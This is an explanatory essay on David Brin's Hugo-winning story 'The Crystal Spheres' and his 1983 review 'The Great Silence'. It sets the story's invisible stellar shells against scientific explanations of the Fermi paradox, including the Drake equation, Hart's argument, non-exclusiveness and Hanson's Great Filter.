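# David Brin's "The Crystal Spheres" as a fictional answer to the Fermi paradox

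## The puzzle of the empty sky and Brin's 1983 review

"The Crystal Spheres", a short story by the American physicist and novelist David Brin, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in January 1984 and won the Hugo Award for best short story the following year. In the story, astronomers find no sign of other civilizations because an invisible shell surrounds every star that has a habitable planet, and only someone inside can break it. *The Great Silence* (1983), which Brin published in an astronomy journal a few months before the story, reviews the serious explanations for this silence. The story is easier to judge for a reader who knows those explanations and the problems with each.

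The galaxy is so old and has so many stars that it should hold many visible civilizations, yet nobody has found any sign of one. Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox. Brin calls the absence of signals, visits, artifacts and large engineering works "the Great Silence."

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunch conversation at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects letters from the three physicists who ate with Enrico Fermi: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk to lunch, the four had talked about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel. At the table Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they all knew he meant extraterrestrials. Konopinski remembered a *New Yorker* cartoon about saucers and stolen trash cans, which Jones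 traced to the issue of May 20, 1950, placing the lunch in that summer. York recalled that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of earthlike planets, of life and of lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over.

York remembered, less clearly, that Fermi then wondered whether interstellar flight was impossible or never worth the effort. Drawing on such recollections, Robert Gray argued in 2015 that the paradox is misnamed, since Fermi had doubted interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens. The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagreed in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), arguing that the origin of the name has no bearing on the problem and that physical visits are only one of many traces a civilization might leave. Brin had widened the question in the same way in 1983.

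The argument came from the astrophysicist Michael Hart, whose *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from what he called "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. Hart then tried to rule out every explanation except that no such beings exist. Travel is slow but feasible, since a nuclear-powered ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel. If each colony sends out colonies of its own, a frontier moving at that speed crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers pause between voyages for as long as the voyages last. The galaxy is some ten billion years old. If aliens exist but have not had time to reach Earth, the first starfaring species must have appeared within two million years of us, after five thousand such intervals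 in which none did.

Hart's reply to explanations based on alien psychology mattered most for Brin's review. Hart argued that such an explanation works only if it holds for every species at every point in its history. Even if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, they might have changed their minds by 599,000 BC, and their preferences would not explain why nobody came from Sirius.

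In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization could send self-replicating probes instead of settlers. The probes would mine each system they reached and build copies of themselves, so their number would grow exponentially. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) uses estimates by Hart and Tipler to put the time to fill the galaxy at between one million and a hundred million years. Jones had calculated sixty million years for settlers in slow ships, and Brin adopted that figure. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so a single species expanding at Jones's pace could have filled the galaxy 75 times over since Earth formed.

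"Contact optimists", Brin's term for those who think intelligent life is common, looked for reasons the expansion might be slow. Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed that advanced societies stop growing in number and so feel little pressure to move. They added that immortal beings would be too cautious for starflight. In *Xenology*, his popular version of the review for *Analog*, Brin judged their assumptions extremely conservative and noted that even these made it only barely possible that the nearest expanding species had not yet reached us. The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected on economic grounds that a civilization short of room could build habitats around its own star for far less than it would cost to settle another. That may well be true of most civilizations, but it answers Hart only if no species ever travels for some other reason.

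### The Drake equation and what Brin added

Drake had given the optimists their basic tool, a formula for the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy at one time. It served as the agenda for a 1961 meeting at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia. In the notation of the *Analog* article it reads:

N = R × P × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Early estimate |
|---|---|---|
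| R | suitable stars formed per year, averaged over the galaxy's life | about 1 |
| P | fraction of those stars with planets in stable orbits | near 1 |
| n_e | planets per system with the conditions for life | near 1 |
| f_l | fraction of those planets on which life arises | 1 |
| f_i | fraction of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.1 |
| f_c | fraction of intelligent species that build a technological civilization | 0.1 |
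| L | average lifespan of such a species, in years | unknown |

Multiplying the estimates gives N = 0.01 L. The galaxy then has ten civilizations if they last a thousand years, and a million if they last a hundred million years. Sagan and others favoured roughly the higher number, which puts neighbouring civilizations typically a few hundred light-years apart.

Every civilization in this formula stays on its own planet until it dies. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) recounts that a group led by Walters had already added a factor for expansion in 1980, based on the share of civilizations that wish to expand, the share of systems worth settling, the number of stars within reach and the number of waves of settlement. Brin went further, telling readers of *Analog* that the equation was "short about three factors": the speed of expansion, the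 lifetime of a settled site, and the ease with which humans and aliens would notice each other.

According to a lecturer's summary of the 1983 paper *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin's equation gives C, the probability of contact between humanity and an alien species, whereas Drake's gives a number of civilisations. C is a sum over all the species that arise independently. Each species' contribution depends on how many neighbouring systems it has settled, out of the total number of stars sampled, and on its "contact cross-section", A. In physics, a cross-section is the size of the target that one particle presents to another. A species has a small A if it hides or sends its messages along narrow beams that never cross our telescopes.

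The number of settled systems depends on how dense the stars are, how far the species has spread, and how long each colony survives, which Brin wrote as L′ to distinguish it from the lifespan on the home world. L′ makes a surprisingly large difference. Hart counted about 100 stars within 20 light-years of the Sun. At that density, a species that holds every star out to 300 light-years holds some 340,000 systems. If each colony dies after a thousand years while the frontier advances at 1.6 percent of the speed of light, only a shell 16 light-years thick remains inhabited, with about 51,000 systems. When the radius doubles, the number of systems in the full sphere grows eightfold, but the number in the shell grows only about fourfold. Once the shell has outgrown the thin disk of the galaxy, it becomes a ring, and its population grows only in proportion to the radius. The colonies in the ring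 may eventually all die out.

The speed in that example, 0.016 of the speed of light, is one of the estimates in Brin's review and allows for the pauses in which colonies build up their industry. It comes from a different model than Jones's estimate of sixty million years. At 0.016c, a settlement front would cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in about six million years. Other researchers argued that filling the galaxy could take as long as two billion years. According to the summary, the reply was that the galaxy's rotation, which carries settled stars away from one another, would cut this to 500 million years, about a ninth of Earth's age.

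Brin also reviewed the older factors and found none small enough to explain the silence. Life left traces on Earth within 700 to 900 million years of the planet's formation, so its origin does not look like a rare accident. For intelligence, Brin relied on convergence, the tendency of unrelated lineages to evolve the same design. Dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs share a body shape, and dolphins and apes seem to have reached a similar level of intelligence by separate routes. One planet is weak evidence for either point, but if both hold, the explanation must lie in how long civilizations last, how they spread, or how they behave towards us.

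### The test of non-exclusiveness

Brin needed a rule for comparing explanations, and the one that has lasted is non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. An explanation should therefore not require every species to behave alike for separate reasons. This principle generalizes Hart's objection about the Vegans. Hart used the objection to argue that no other civilizations exist, while Brin used the principle to sort explanations that allow for them.

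Ćirković restates the principle as a preference for explanations with few independent causes. Nuclear war could explain the galaxy's silence only if thousands of planets fought separate wars that all happened to end the same way. A gamma-ray burst, an explosion powerful enough to cause extinctions across a large part of the galaxy, would explain it with one cause. Brin's version of the principle is slightly different because it concerns how varied living things are likely to be, while Ćirković's concerns how many coincidences a theory may rely on. In practice, the two versions mostly rule out the same explanations.

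Any explanation also has to fit the fossil record. On the chronology Brin used, the only life on Earth for about two billion years was prokaryotic, meaning simple single cells without a nucleus. Brin pointed out that a visiting starship's crew could have changed this just by being careless with its garbage or its latrine, because more advanced microbes would have had a whole planet to themselves. The fossil record shows no such change. This is a stronger observation than Fact A, which concerns only the present, and it counts against brief stopovers as well as settlement. It does not count against visitors who sterilized their equipment or stayed in orbit, and it leaves open what happened around other stars.

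### Seven families of explanation

The *Analog* article sorts the possible explanations into seven families. The first is solitude, meaning that humans are the only technological species around. Habitable planets may be rare, or the step to life or to intelligence may be much harder than it seems. Brin also includes here anything that kills civilizations within decades, including "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that home in on new radio signals and destroy their senders.

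The second, "magical" technology, would be some discovery that makes both radio and colonization pointless. Brin found it hard to imagine any species giving up the electromagnetic spectrum altogether. In "macrolife," starfarers grow so used to living in ships that they lose interest in planets, and might then either cherish living worlds or break them up for building material. In "seniors only," species move on to other interests after a period of expansion, or become immortal and timid, as Sagan and Newman proposed.

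"Low rent" covers reasons why Earth in particular might be hard to reach or not worth having. Life on Earth is built from left-handed amino acids, and if the rest of the galaxy uses the mirror-image form, settlers would find nothing here to eat. Or fast travel may work only by way of black holes, so that civilization clusters around them. Brin attached a selection effect to this idea, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where conditions allow it. If there had been a usable black hole nearby, somebody would have settled Earth long ago and humans would never have evolved. We should therefore expect to see none nearby, whether or not such travel is possible.

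Science fiction readers were most familiar with the quarantine explanations, in which aliens exist but deliberately leave us alone. The radio astronomer John Ball had compared Earth to a zoo or a wildlife preserve in 1973. Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris suggested a more self-interested motive for waiting. A galactic radio club would gain more from a newcomer whose experience is unlike anyone else's, and early contact would turn that newcomer into a consumer of others' information. The aliens might also be protecting what Brin called nursery worlds, planets left undisturbed long enough for their life to evolve intelligence.

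Brin's objection to quarantine comes from astronomy. Stars at different distances from the galactic centre orbit it at different rates, so the Sun's neighbours change over time. A species of conservationists may surround us in one epoch, but ten million years later the Sun may have drifted into the territory of a less scrupulous species. For the quarantine to last through all of Earth's history, practically every civilization along the way would have to respect it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a whole galaxy to one policy when messages cannot travel faster than light.

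The seventh family, migration holocaust, got the most space in the article and is the most plainly Brin's own. It starts from the life cycle of a nursery world. On Earth, evolution took something like three billion years to produce animals complex enough that intelligence might follow. After that, intelligence can evolve much faster. The extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, about 65 million years ago, killed nearly every large land animal, and the descendants of small mammals have since developed cities and radio. A mature nursery world that loses its technological species could probably produce another in a similar time.

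Brin argued that settlers interrupt the cycle because native species are unlikely to evolve intelligence on a planet while a starfaring species occupies it. A long or careless occupation also destroys the animals from which a successor might have evolved. Brin expected careless occupations because, if population pressure drives the expansion, the oldest colonies end up deep inside the settled sphere, with no empty world within reach, and fight over what remains. His model was Polynesia, from which Jones had taken the growth and emigration rates for the sixty-million-year estimate. Brin drew above all on Easter Island, where, in the history he relied on, settlers felled the forest, lost the wood for their boats and fought each other. In this scenario, the advancing frontier leaves behind a growing region of ruined planets, and humans hear nothing because Earth is among the first of them to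 recover.

Brin even wondered whether the dinosaurs died in a local episode of this kind, when an asteroid was aimed at somebody's colony, but he placed the idea near the bottom of the catalogue. The lecturer who summarized *The 'Great Silence'* objected to the larger theory because making Earth the first nursery to recover violates non-exclusiveness, the rule Brin applied to everyone else. The single-celled era is also hard to explain. If waves of settlers repeatedly sweep the galaxy, they missed Earth for two billion years, long enough to fill the galaxy more than thirty times at Jones's rate. Brin could answer that the waves are rare or patchy, but either answer weakens the claim that they explain a silence over the whole sky.

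Even so, the theory did well by the review's standards. In the conclusion of the 1983 paper, which Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprinted at length, Brin found only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness: deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", the paper's name for the ruin that settlers leave behind. In both, one reckless or paranoid species can silence a whole region, so neither requires other species to behave the same way. Brin called the two depressing to consider and adopted neither. The paper compares the hypotheses, and in it Brin criticizes both optimists and pessimists for personal bias and a lack of detailed comparative study. In *DAVID BRIN looks at space exploration and seti*, he describes the paper's aim as "attempting to catalog all of the theories then floating around", and complains that in a field with no known subject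 matter, bright people tend to seize on one explanation and deride the rest.

The review's last paragraphs are gentler. Brin thought that a noble species might appear from time to time, though he did not believe that older species must be wiser than humans. If such a culture lived long enough, it might have taught every later starfaring species to respect the hidden potential of young worlds. That would give different species a shared reason to keep the quarantine, which the explanation otherwise lacks, but Brin offered this as a hope and did not say how the teaching would survive after the culture was gone. The Great Silence might then be like the quiet of a child's nursery, where the adults speak softly to avoid disturbing the infant's dreams.

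## The story of January 1984 and the rules of its spheres

*Analog* published Brin's popular article on the Fermi paradox in May 1983 and "The Crystal Spheres" in January 1984. Some of the article's arguments reappear in the story, nearly unchanged, as the memories of a man thousands of years old. The magazine *Lightspeed* has reprinted the full story online.

The narrator, Joshua, belongs to a nearly extinct service of "deepspacers", starship officers who spend most of the centuries frozen and wake now and then to begin another life. He runs words together ("alivewarm", "greatdepression"), which is how the goodstars and badstars get their names. Brin begins near the end, with the newly thawed Joshua hiking in Sicily, and tells the rest in flashbacks. The summary below is in chronological order.

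### From the *Seeker* to a second broken shell

In the story's twenty-first century, telescopes on the Moon pick up traces of life on planets of nearby yellow suns, and people begin to ask where everybody is. Joshua recalls the same reasoning that appears in Brin's review, including the detail of the leaky latrine. Philosophers of that century also use Brin's name for the puzzle, the Great Silence, and hope that starships will solve it.

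The first starship is the *Seeker*, an asteroid ship half the size of Pluto's moon Charon. It sets out for a green planet of the star Tau Ceti with colonists who know that only their descendants will arrive. On the way they plan to study the Oort Cloud, the swarm of comets around the outer solar system, and find out why nearly all comets are the same size, a few miles across. The ship is travelling at one percent of the speed of light when it hits the inner face of an unknown barrier. The barrier bulges outward with the ship for light-minutes, giving the crew time to send one frantic laser message home, and then shatters. Nobody finds the wreck. The number of comets rises from ten billion to ten quadrillion, and a great many of them fall towards the planets.

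The war against the comets lasts two centuries and kills almost half of humanity. Joshua is born into it and spends his first hundred years in small ships, blasting and herding ice. The people of the asteroid belt steer whole cities, with millions aboard, into the path of the comets to save Earth, a world they know only from books. Letting Earth go might be more sensible, since more than half of all people by then live in space colonies, which are much easier to defend than a planet. Joshua calls the belt people's choice a kind of divine madness, and it matters later in the story.

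When the comets are under control, humanity builds better ships and tries again. Joshua has to wait for a berth on the twelfth ship, which saves his life, because the first seven never come back. Each crew sends home a jubilant report about the green world ahead and then hits a shell around the star, this time from outside. The collision crushes the ship but does not break the shell. People need centuries just to learn how to detect the shells.

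Some try to manage without earthlike planets. They settle the badstars (red giants, red dwarfs, close binaries, unstable suns), which have no shells around them, and build asteroid cities like the ones at home. Every colony fails within a few generations because the settlers lose interest in having children. The therapists of the age connect this with the madness of the comet war and decide that humans can live on asteroids only if there is a blue world in their sky. Brin had written in the May 1983 article that settlers could do without nice planets as long as they found stable stars with asteroid belts. The story has to rule this out, because otherwise some humans could have spread from one red dwarf to the next and ignored the shells.

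The despair is worst for about three centuries, then persists in a milder form for millennia. Most people carry on with occasional bouts of depression, and some end their lives. The deepspacers agree to stop exploring, since each expedition raises hopes and then dashes them. In exchange, the authorities send out a billion robot probes and promise to let the deepspacers investigate any report of a broken shell. About ten thousand years after the *Seeker*, one probe finds a goodstar surrounded by glimmering fragments.

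That star lies in a small neighbouring galaxy in Sculptor. Twelve deepspacers set out in an old ship, the *Pelenor*, with ten thousand frozen colonists who will wake only if there is somewhere for them to live. The trip takes twelve years by the ship's clocks, using wormholes and other faster-than-light shortcuts. The crew pass at least two hundred goodstars, some with blue planets they can see but cannot reach. From one goodstar they pick up radio transmissions from a technological civilization, only the fourth that humans have ever found. They spend a happy year setting up instruments to listen to it, until they conclude that its members are a hive species with no conception of space travel. They leave the instruments running and move on.

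As the *Pelenor* nears its target, Joshua sits with one hand on a switch that would destroy the ship. Open goodstars are so rare that any other starfarers would want to know where the visitors had come from, which would lead them to Earth. The system is deserted. Its former inhabitants moved every asteroid into orderly orbits and left forests growing under domes on twenty moons, but the crew detect no signals and no working machines. One planet has plenty of water and "left-handed" life like Earth's, so the story avoids an obstacle from Brin's 1983 catalogue, the planet where settlers find nothing they can digest. The crew name the planet Quest, circle it for hours and cry.

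Over the next two years, archaeologists learn to read the records of the vanished people, who called themselves the Nataral. They had two legs and nine fingers, and unlike the other species that humans had overheard, they were individuals and explorers. They wanted room to grow and neighbours, but by the time they built a starship they had given up on finding any neighbours, because the sky was silent and nobody had ever visited. Within weeks of the launch, their own shell shattered, and the comets almost wrecked their civilization.

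The translators spend two weeks checking this passage. Humans had spent millennia trying to break the shells around other stars, as the *Seeker* had accidentally broken the Sun's. Now they have a second case that matches their own, since the Nataral also broke exactly one shell, the one around their home star.

### How the shells work

With that discovery the crew know all the rules they are ever going to know:

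- Shells surround goodstars. Badstars have none.
- A shell crushes whatever anyone sends in. Ice closes on the object from every side until megatons of water bury it, and the result is a new comet.
- Ordinary starlight passes inward. Modulated light and radio, meaning waves that somebody has varied in order to carry a message, do not, and neither does "intelligence of any form". If someone outside aims a focused beam at a shell, the shell forms a mirror and reflects it.
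- The radio noise that the inhabitants make passes outward, so outsiders can listen.
- A shell breaks only from inside.

The last rule means that visitors can never open a star, however advanced they are. Seven ships hit shells from outside and all seven became comets, and ten thousand years of better technology made no difference. Visitors have to wait until the people inside build a ship and accidentally break the shell, as the crew of the *Seeker* did. Every open goodstar was therefore once the home of a species that went to space, which makes it a kind of monument to that species as well as a place to settle.

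A message between two stars may have to cross two shells, and although the sender's shell lets it out, the receiver's shell stops it. Before the *Seeker*, then, humans could have been surrounded by civilizations sending signals and heard nothing, because the Sun's shell would have blocked every transmission. Afterwards they could hear signals, but they found only four civilizations in ten thousand years, so the barrier accounts for only part of the silence in the story. The Nataral had likewise concluded that life is everywhere, but that intelligence arises slowly and rarely, and often in forms that have no interest in other planets.

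Brin gives the size of a shell only indirectly. The *Pelenor* stops just outside one at two light-days from its star, about 350 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Charon is said to lie a tenth of the way to the Sun's shell, which gives roughly the same size. Astronomers place the real Oort Cloud much farther out. Brin doesn't explain what a shell is made of or how the *Seeker* broke one. Joshua reports a theory that the ship broke the shell because its crew did not know it existed, but nobody in the story can test this.

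Brin had studied comets himself. His doctoral dissertation, *Evolution of Cometary Nuclei as Influenced by a Dust Component* (1981), examines what happens to a comet's solid body when it is made of ice mixed with dust and pebbles. As the surface ice turns to gas, some of the grains it leaves behind blow away with the gas, and the rest build up into a layer that changes how the Sun's heat reaches the ice below. Brin worked out the balance between the push of the gas and the comet's weak gravity, and used it to explain why some comets suddenly flare up. He later wrote the novel *Heart of the Comet* with the physicist Gregory Benford.

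The dissertation is about how comets age, so the story's account of shells making them is invented. It may still be an inside joke. The *Seeker*'s crew wanted to know why comets are all about the same size, and no character explains it. But if a shell wraps each intruder in ice, at least some of the comets that had puzzled astronomers for centuries could have begun as intruders.

### The obelisk

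So far the shells look like a cruel joke, and Joshua uses almost those words. The universe is full of blue planets, and every one is sealed inside a shell. Joshua says deepspacers are the people who have pressed their faces against the candy store window. The discovery that shells break only from inside seems to make things worse, because it means humans can never open the shell around another star.

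Then the archaeologists dig up an obelisk on which the Nataral recorded their last days. Garcia Cardenas, the expedition's chief linguist, takes Joshua to it at night and lets him read the inscription by touch. The Nataral had been bitter for even longer than humans. After ages of searching, their probes had found five other open worlds, and the obelisk lists their coordinates. Joshua's throat catches at the size of the gift. But a confusing passage about black holes and time follows, and when he finally understands it, the five planets seem unimportant by comparison.

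Joshua asks himself what would have happened without the shells. Most intelligent species might have stayed at home, but sooner or later each galaxy would have produced an aggressive, colonizing one. The first of these would have taken every watery planet and asteroid belt it came to, as humans would have done. Earth was desirable for three billion years, and for most of that time nothing living there could have resisted settlers. In the terms of the 1983 review, settlers would have occupied the nursery worlds long before intelligent species could evolve on them, so those who now curse the shells exist only because a shell kept the first starfarers out.

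This is the selection effect that Brin attached to black holes in the review, now applied to the whole sky. But in the article's migration theory, humans evolved "almost too late", just ahead of the next wave of settlers, while in the story there have been no waves. The few species that got out found other star systems sealed, as humans did, and the busy galaxy of old science fiction is still a billion years or more in the future. On his page for the story collection *The River of Time*, Brin puts the premise as a question: what if humanity is early instead of late?

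At the foot of the obelisk, Joshua jumps to the conclusion that the shells have a purpose and asks whether this is what they are "for". Cardenas smiles and replies, "Watch out for teleology", which is the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. The shells may seem to show a creator's hand, Cardenas says, but they might be "simply circumstance". All anyone knows is that without them there would be less intelligence in the universe, and no humans.

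Nobody in the story finds a builder of the shells or any trace of one, but some plot summaries leave out this exchange and describe the shells as installed by somebody to stop one species from taking over. In a 2024 review for the blog Classics of Science Fiction, James Wallace Harris correctly reads the story as leaving open whether the shells are natural, divine or engineered, although he finds that it has a theological flavour. Cardenas has a stronger argument than Joshua. Even if the shells were natural and had no purpose, only the creatures they had sheltered could wonder about their purpose, and those creatures would still feel looked after.

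### The chain of inheritance

The shells let a species grow up but then leave it isolated in an almost empty universe. Joshua thinks about the first starfarers, who could not have found an open star or anyone to talk to until the next shell broke. He supposes they despaired long before then.

The Nataral were not the first species to break out, and the obelisk shows how they coped. An older people, the Thwoozoon, had passed three suns to the Lap-Klenno, who left four worlds to the Nataral. The Nataral knew of five besides their own, so they must have found one more. Humans now receive all six. Counting Earth, there are seven open worlds and, by the last rule of the shells, seven species that broke out. Brin names only four of them, including humans.

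The worlds are technically on loan. Humans may use them, and any others they find, as long as they treat them kindly, and the Nataral had accepted the same terms. This gives a practical form to Brin's 1983 hope for a tradition of respect for young worlds. In the story, the tradition outlasts its teachers because they leave it in writing, together with the keys. It helps that the agreement covers only six planets, since the shells protect all the rest regardless of how anyone behaves.

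The Nataral had understood that a young species cares most about room, and that once it has room it begins to mind the loneliness. The loan ends then, and the whole species leaves for a particular black hole, where the earlier races are waiting. Time passes more slowly near a very large mass than far from it, an effect called time dilation, so billions of years can go by outside while hardly any pass for the waiting races. The Nataral left millions of years ago, with directions for whoever came next. Brin places them "within the event horizon", the boundary beyond which nothing returns, and a few paragraphs later "at the edge" of the hole, a difference that matters a good deal to the physics.

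Humans could also stay where they are and wait for the other shells to break. But by then they would have become what Joshua calls an ElderRace, the ancient and weary sages of the science fiction his grandfather read. He cannot imagine a sane species choosing that, and would rather stay young until the universe is "a fun place to enjoy". In this version of Brin's nursery, the older species have left the younger ones alone and plan to return, no older, when there are others to meet.

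None of this is urgent for Joshua, because his distant descendants will make the trip. Alice, a fellow officer he has married several times, is one of the first women on Quest to undo centuries of conditioning against having children, and their baby is asleep in the tent while he thinks. The settlers at the badstars had stopped wanting children, but people want them again now that they have a blue planet to live on. In the morning, Joshua and Alice plan to start building a house.

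### Publication and the author's note

The story won its Hugo at the 1985 World Science Fiction Convention in Melbourne. The Hugo Awards' *1985 Hugo Awards* lists the other finalists, which were by Lucius Shepard, Kim Stanley Robinson and three others. Brin's "Cyclops" was a finalist for best novella that year but lost to John Varley. "The Crystal Spheres" also won *Analog*'s readers' poll and came second in the Locus Awards, according to *David Brin Titles* in the awards database sfadb.

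Brin included the story in his 1986 collection *The River of Time*. The online magazine *Lightspeed* reprinted it in May 2018 (Issue 96), and Subterranean Press included it in a large retrospective, *The Best of David Brin*, in 2021. Publishers Weekly's 2021 review of the retrospective singled out the story as a "clever response" to the debate about why no aliens have been in touch. Amazing Stories published a new edition of the book in 2026, and Brin's page advertising it describes "The Crystal Spheres" first.

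In *The River of Time*, Brin added a note on the argument behind the story. He describes how bad-tempered the dispute had become between Tipler, who thought humans were probably alone, and Sagan, who thought the galaxy was probably full of life. Brin says he won no friends by suggesting that both camps would learn more from careful thought and data than from yelling at each other.

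## How well the spheres explain the silence

In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), Brin wrote that some explanations of the silence are "chillingly plausible" and others "just short of impossible". The shells pass several of the tests in his 1983 review, even though they sound like one of the nearly impossible explanations. The scientists cited below were not writing about the story, so applying their criteria to it is a thought experiment, as are the calculations of the shells' size and weight.

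### What the shells get right

Many explanations account for the absence of either alien visitors or alien signals, but not both. If starflight is impossible, aliens could still transmit. Their exclusive use of narrow radio beams would explain why we hear nothing, but not why no one has visited. A good explanation has to account for both, as Ćirković argued against Gray. A shell around the Sun would block both ships and messages. It also fits the fossil record, because it would have kept out careless visitors as well as settlers.

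The shells themselves satisfy non-exclusiveness because a physical barrier works on every species, whatever that species wants. They also avoid Brin's objection to quarantine, since each shell travels with its star and keeps working whoever the neighbours are as the galaxy turns. Because the shells need no guards, they avoid a further problem that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised in *The Great Filter*. He doubted that anyone could keep large nature preserves in space, since it would take substantial resources to stop poachers from slipping in.

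In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out that any mechanism behind the silence "must be extremely reliable". If 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the puzzle would hardly change, because a galaxy that had produced a million of them would still have ten thousand. The shells in Brin's story are reliable enough, since no ship has ever got through one from outside, but as their inventor he could make them as reliable as he liked.

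The shells do less to explain why astronomers see no large engineering works. Ordinary light passes through them, so a star surrounded by solar collectors should look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. Shells would prevent a species from doing this to a whole galaxy. This agrees with a survey of about 100,000 galaxies, cited by Sandberg and colleagues, which found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. But a species could still surround its own star. The Nataral rearranged every asteroid they had, and if many species built on a larger scale than that, we ought to have noticed some of them.

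### The selection argument

Joshua's reasoning on his last night in the story does not depend on the details of the shells. It has four steps:

1. In a galaxy without barriers, some species sooner or later begins to expand.
2. That species reaches every usable star system in much less time than Earth has existed.
3. Native species do not evolve intelligence on a planet where settlers live.
4. A species that did evolve on its own planet must therefore live somewhere the settlers never came.

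Brin had defended the third step in *Analog*, but allowed two exceptions. Settlers might leave large parts of a planet wild, or engineer the local animals towards intelligence, which he called "Uplift".

Humans evolved on Earth, so on this reasoning nobody settled it, whether because something protected it or because no expanding species arose early enough and near enough to reach it. Given that we evolved here, the chance that Earth was left alone is close to one both if there are shells and if humans are the only technological species in the galaxy, so the fact that it was left alone cannot favour either hypothesis over the other.

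Cardenas goes further and tells Joshua that humans would not exist without the shells. He has evidence for this, because he knows of several species that went to space long before humans did and wanted more room. Real astronomers don't know whether any species in our galaxy has ever done so.

The argument also covers only Earth's past. Humans could have evolved on an unsettled planet and still picked up radio signals from many civilizations in our galaxy, or seen another galaxy that settlers had rebuilt. Hanson notes that our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, and that simple "dead" physical processes explain all of them well. To account for the silent sky, Brin's shells must block messages and hold back expansion everywhere.

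The spheres would also resolve a puzzle that the physicist Ken Olum posed in 2004 about why we belong to a small civilization, but so would any other obstacle to expansion. Suppose that 99 percent of civilizations are about as small as ours, with ten billion members each, and that the rest have spread through whole galaxies and have ten billion billion members each. Only about one individual in ten million then belongs to a small civilization, so it is odd that we do. If shells keep every civilization small, it is no longer odd. Ćirković, who describes the puzzle in his 2009 review, finds flaws in Olum's reasoning.

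### The stars without shells

Red dwarfs alone make up roughly three quarters of the galaxy's stars, and they have no shells because they are badstars. Most of the galaxy is therefore open to anyone who can live on asteroids. Brin keeps it empty by having the settlers there stop wanting children.

He shows this only for humans, and Joshua calls it "a flaw in our character". Every other starfaring species would need the same flaw, though each evolved on a different planet with its own history. Non-exclusiveness is meant to rule out this sort of coincidence. Brin himself had suggested in *Analog* that people from the asteroid belt might prefer new asteroids to "dirty planets".

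Evolution makes the coincidence harder to believe. Hanson argues that a few individuals of one species are enough to fill an empty niche, even if all other life is uninterested, and that natural selection can strongly favor whatever made them try. If most people in a badstar colony stop having children but a few families keep having them, all later generations will descend from those families. Brin could reply that the colonies collapse too quickly for this to happen. That may be true of any one colony, but it would have to be true of every attempt by every species over millions of years.

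In the abstract of *The Great Silence*, Brin had written that "space-faring species, or their machine surrogates, should pervade the Galaxy". Humanity in the story has a billion robot probes and thinking computers that help govern it. If the probes could build copies of themselves from asteroids, as Tipler proposed, they could fill the badstars without any settlers, because machines would not need a blue world in their sky. Brin does not explain why nobody builds such probes.

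Settlers or machines at the badstars still could not enter the solar system or signal it while the Sun's shell was whole, so even a galaxy full of them would leave Earth unvisited and its radio telescopes silent. But we should be able to see their engineering, because most of the nearest stars are red dwarfs. Brin's ending would also no longer work, because a species that broke its shell would find neighbours at once and have no reason to wait beside a black hole.

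### What a shell would have to detect

A shell has to sort light by whether it means something, whereas ordinary barriers sort things by physical properties such as size, electric charge or wavelength. Starlight varies naturally when a star pulsates, or when an orbiting planet dims it at regular intervals by passing in front of it. The shell must let these variations through, because the story's astronomers find planets while the Sun's shell is still intact. Yet it must block any message, even one made by moving a large screen in front of a star. No simple physical property distinguishes the two, and the more efficiently a message is compressed, the more it looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

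To protect Earth through the age of simple cells, the shell also had to be in place billions of years before intelligent life existed here, and possibly before any life did. A shell therefore has to form in response to the prospect of life and later respond to intelligence.

The comets' mass is another problem. If each of the ten quadrillion comets around the Sun's broken shell is three miles across and half as dense as water, together they weigh about a sixth as much as the Sun. Astronomers could not have detected this mass from the planets' orbits, since an even spherical shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it. But Brin does not explain where so much ice came from.

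A builder could have designed the shells to do all this. The hypothesis would then become a form of highly effective quarantine, and the builders' motives would need explaining instead.

### Ćirković's classes and Hanson's filter

Ćirković sorts explanations of the silence by the scientific assumption each rejects. In "solipsist" explanations, the sky is not as it looks, because aliens are or have been nearby without our noticing. "Rare Earth" explanations reject Copernicanism, the assumption that our planet is typical. "Neocatastrophic" explanations reject gradualism, the assumption that processes in the past ran at the same steady pace as today, and attribute the silence to disasters or other sudden changes that hold civilizations back.

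Living planets like Earth are common in the story, so the shells are not a Rare Earth explanation. Ćirković summarizes the neocatastrophic answer as "They have been prevented from coming/manifesting yet", which describes the shells well, except that the cause is not a catastrophe. The shells are probably closest to the Planetarium hypothesis, which the novelist Stephen Baxter proposed in 2000 and Ćirković puts in the solipsist class. In that hypothesis, an advanced civilization surrounds us with a false picture of the sky, whereas a shell shows us the real sky without the messages from other civilizations.

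Ćirković regards solipsist ideas as a last resort, largely because most of them are hard or impossible to test. The shells are easier to test, since one confirmed message from another star or one alien probe in the solar system would show that the Sun has no working shell. But Ćirković also assumes naturalism, the view that no supernatural forces are at work, and it is hard to see how an unplanned natural barrier could recognize intelligence.

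Hanson describes nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the visible universe. The first is the right star system, the last is a "colonization explosion", and present-day humanity is at the eighth. Nothing we can see appears to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter, and in Brin's story the crystal spheres block the ninth step.

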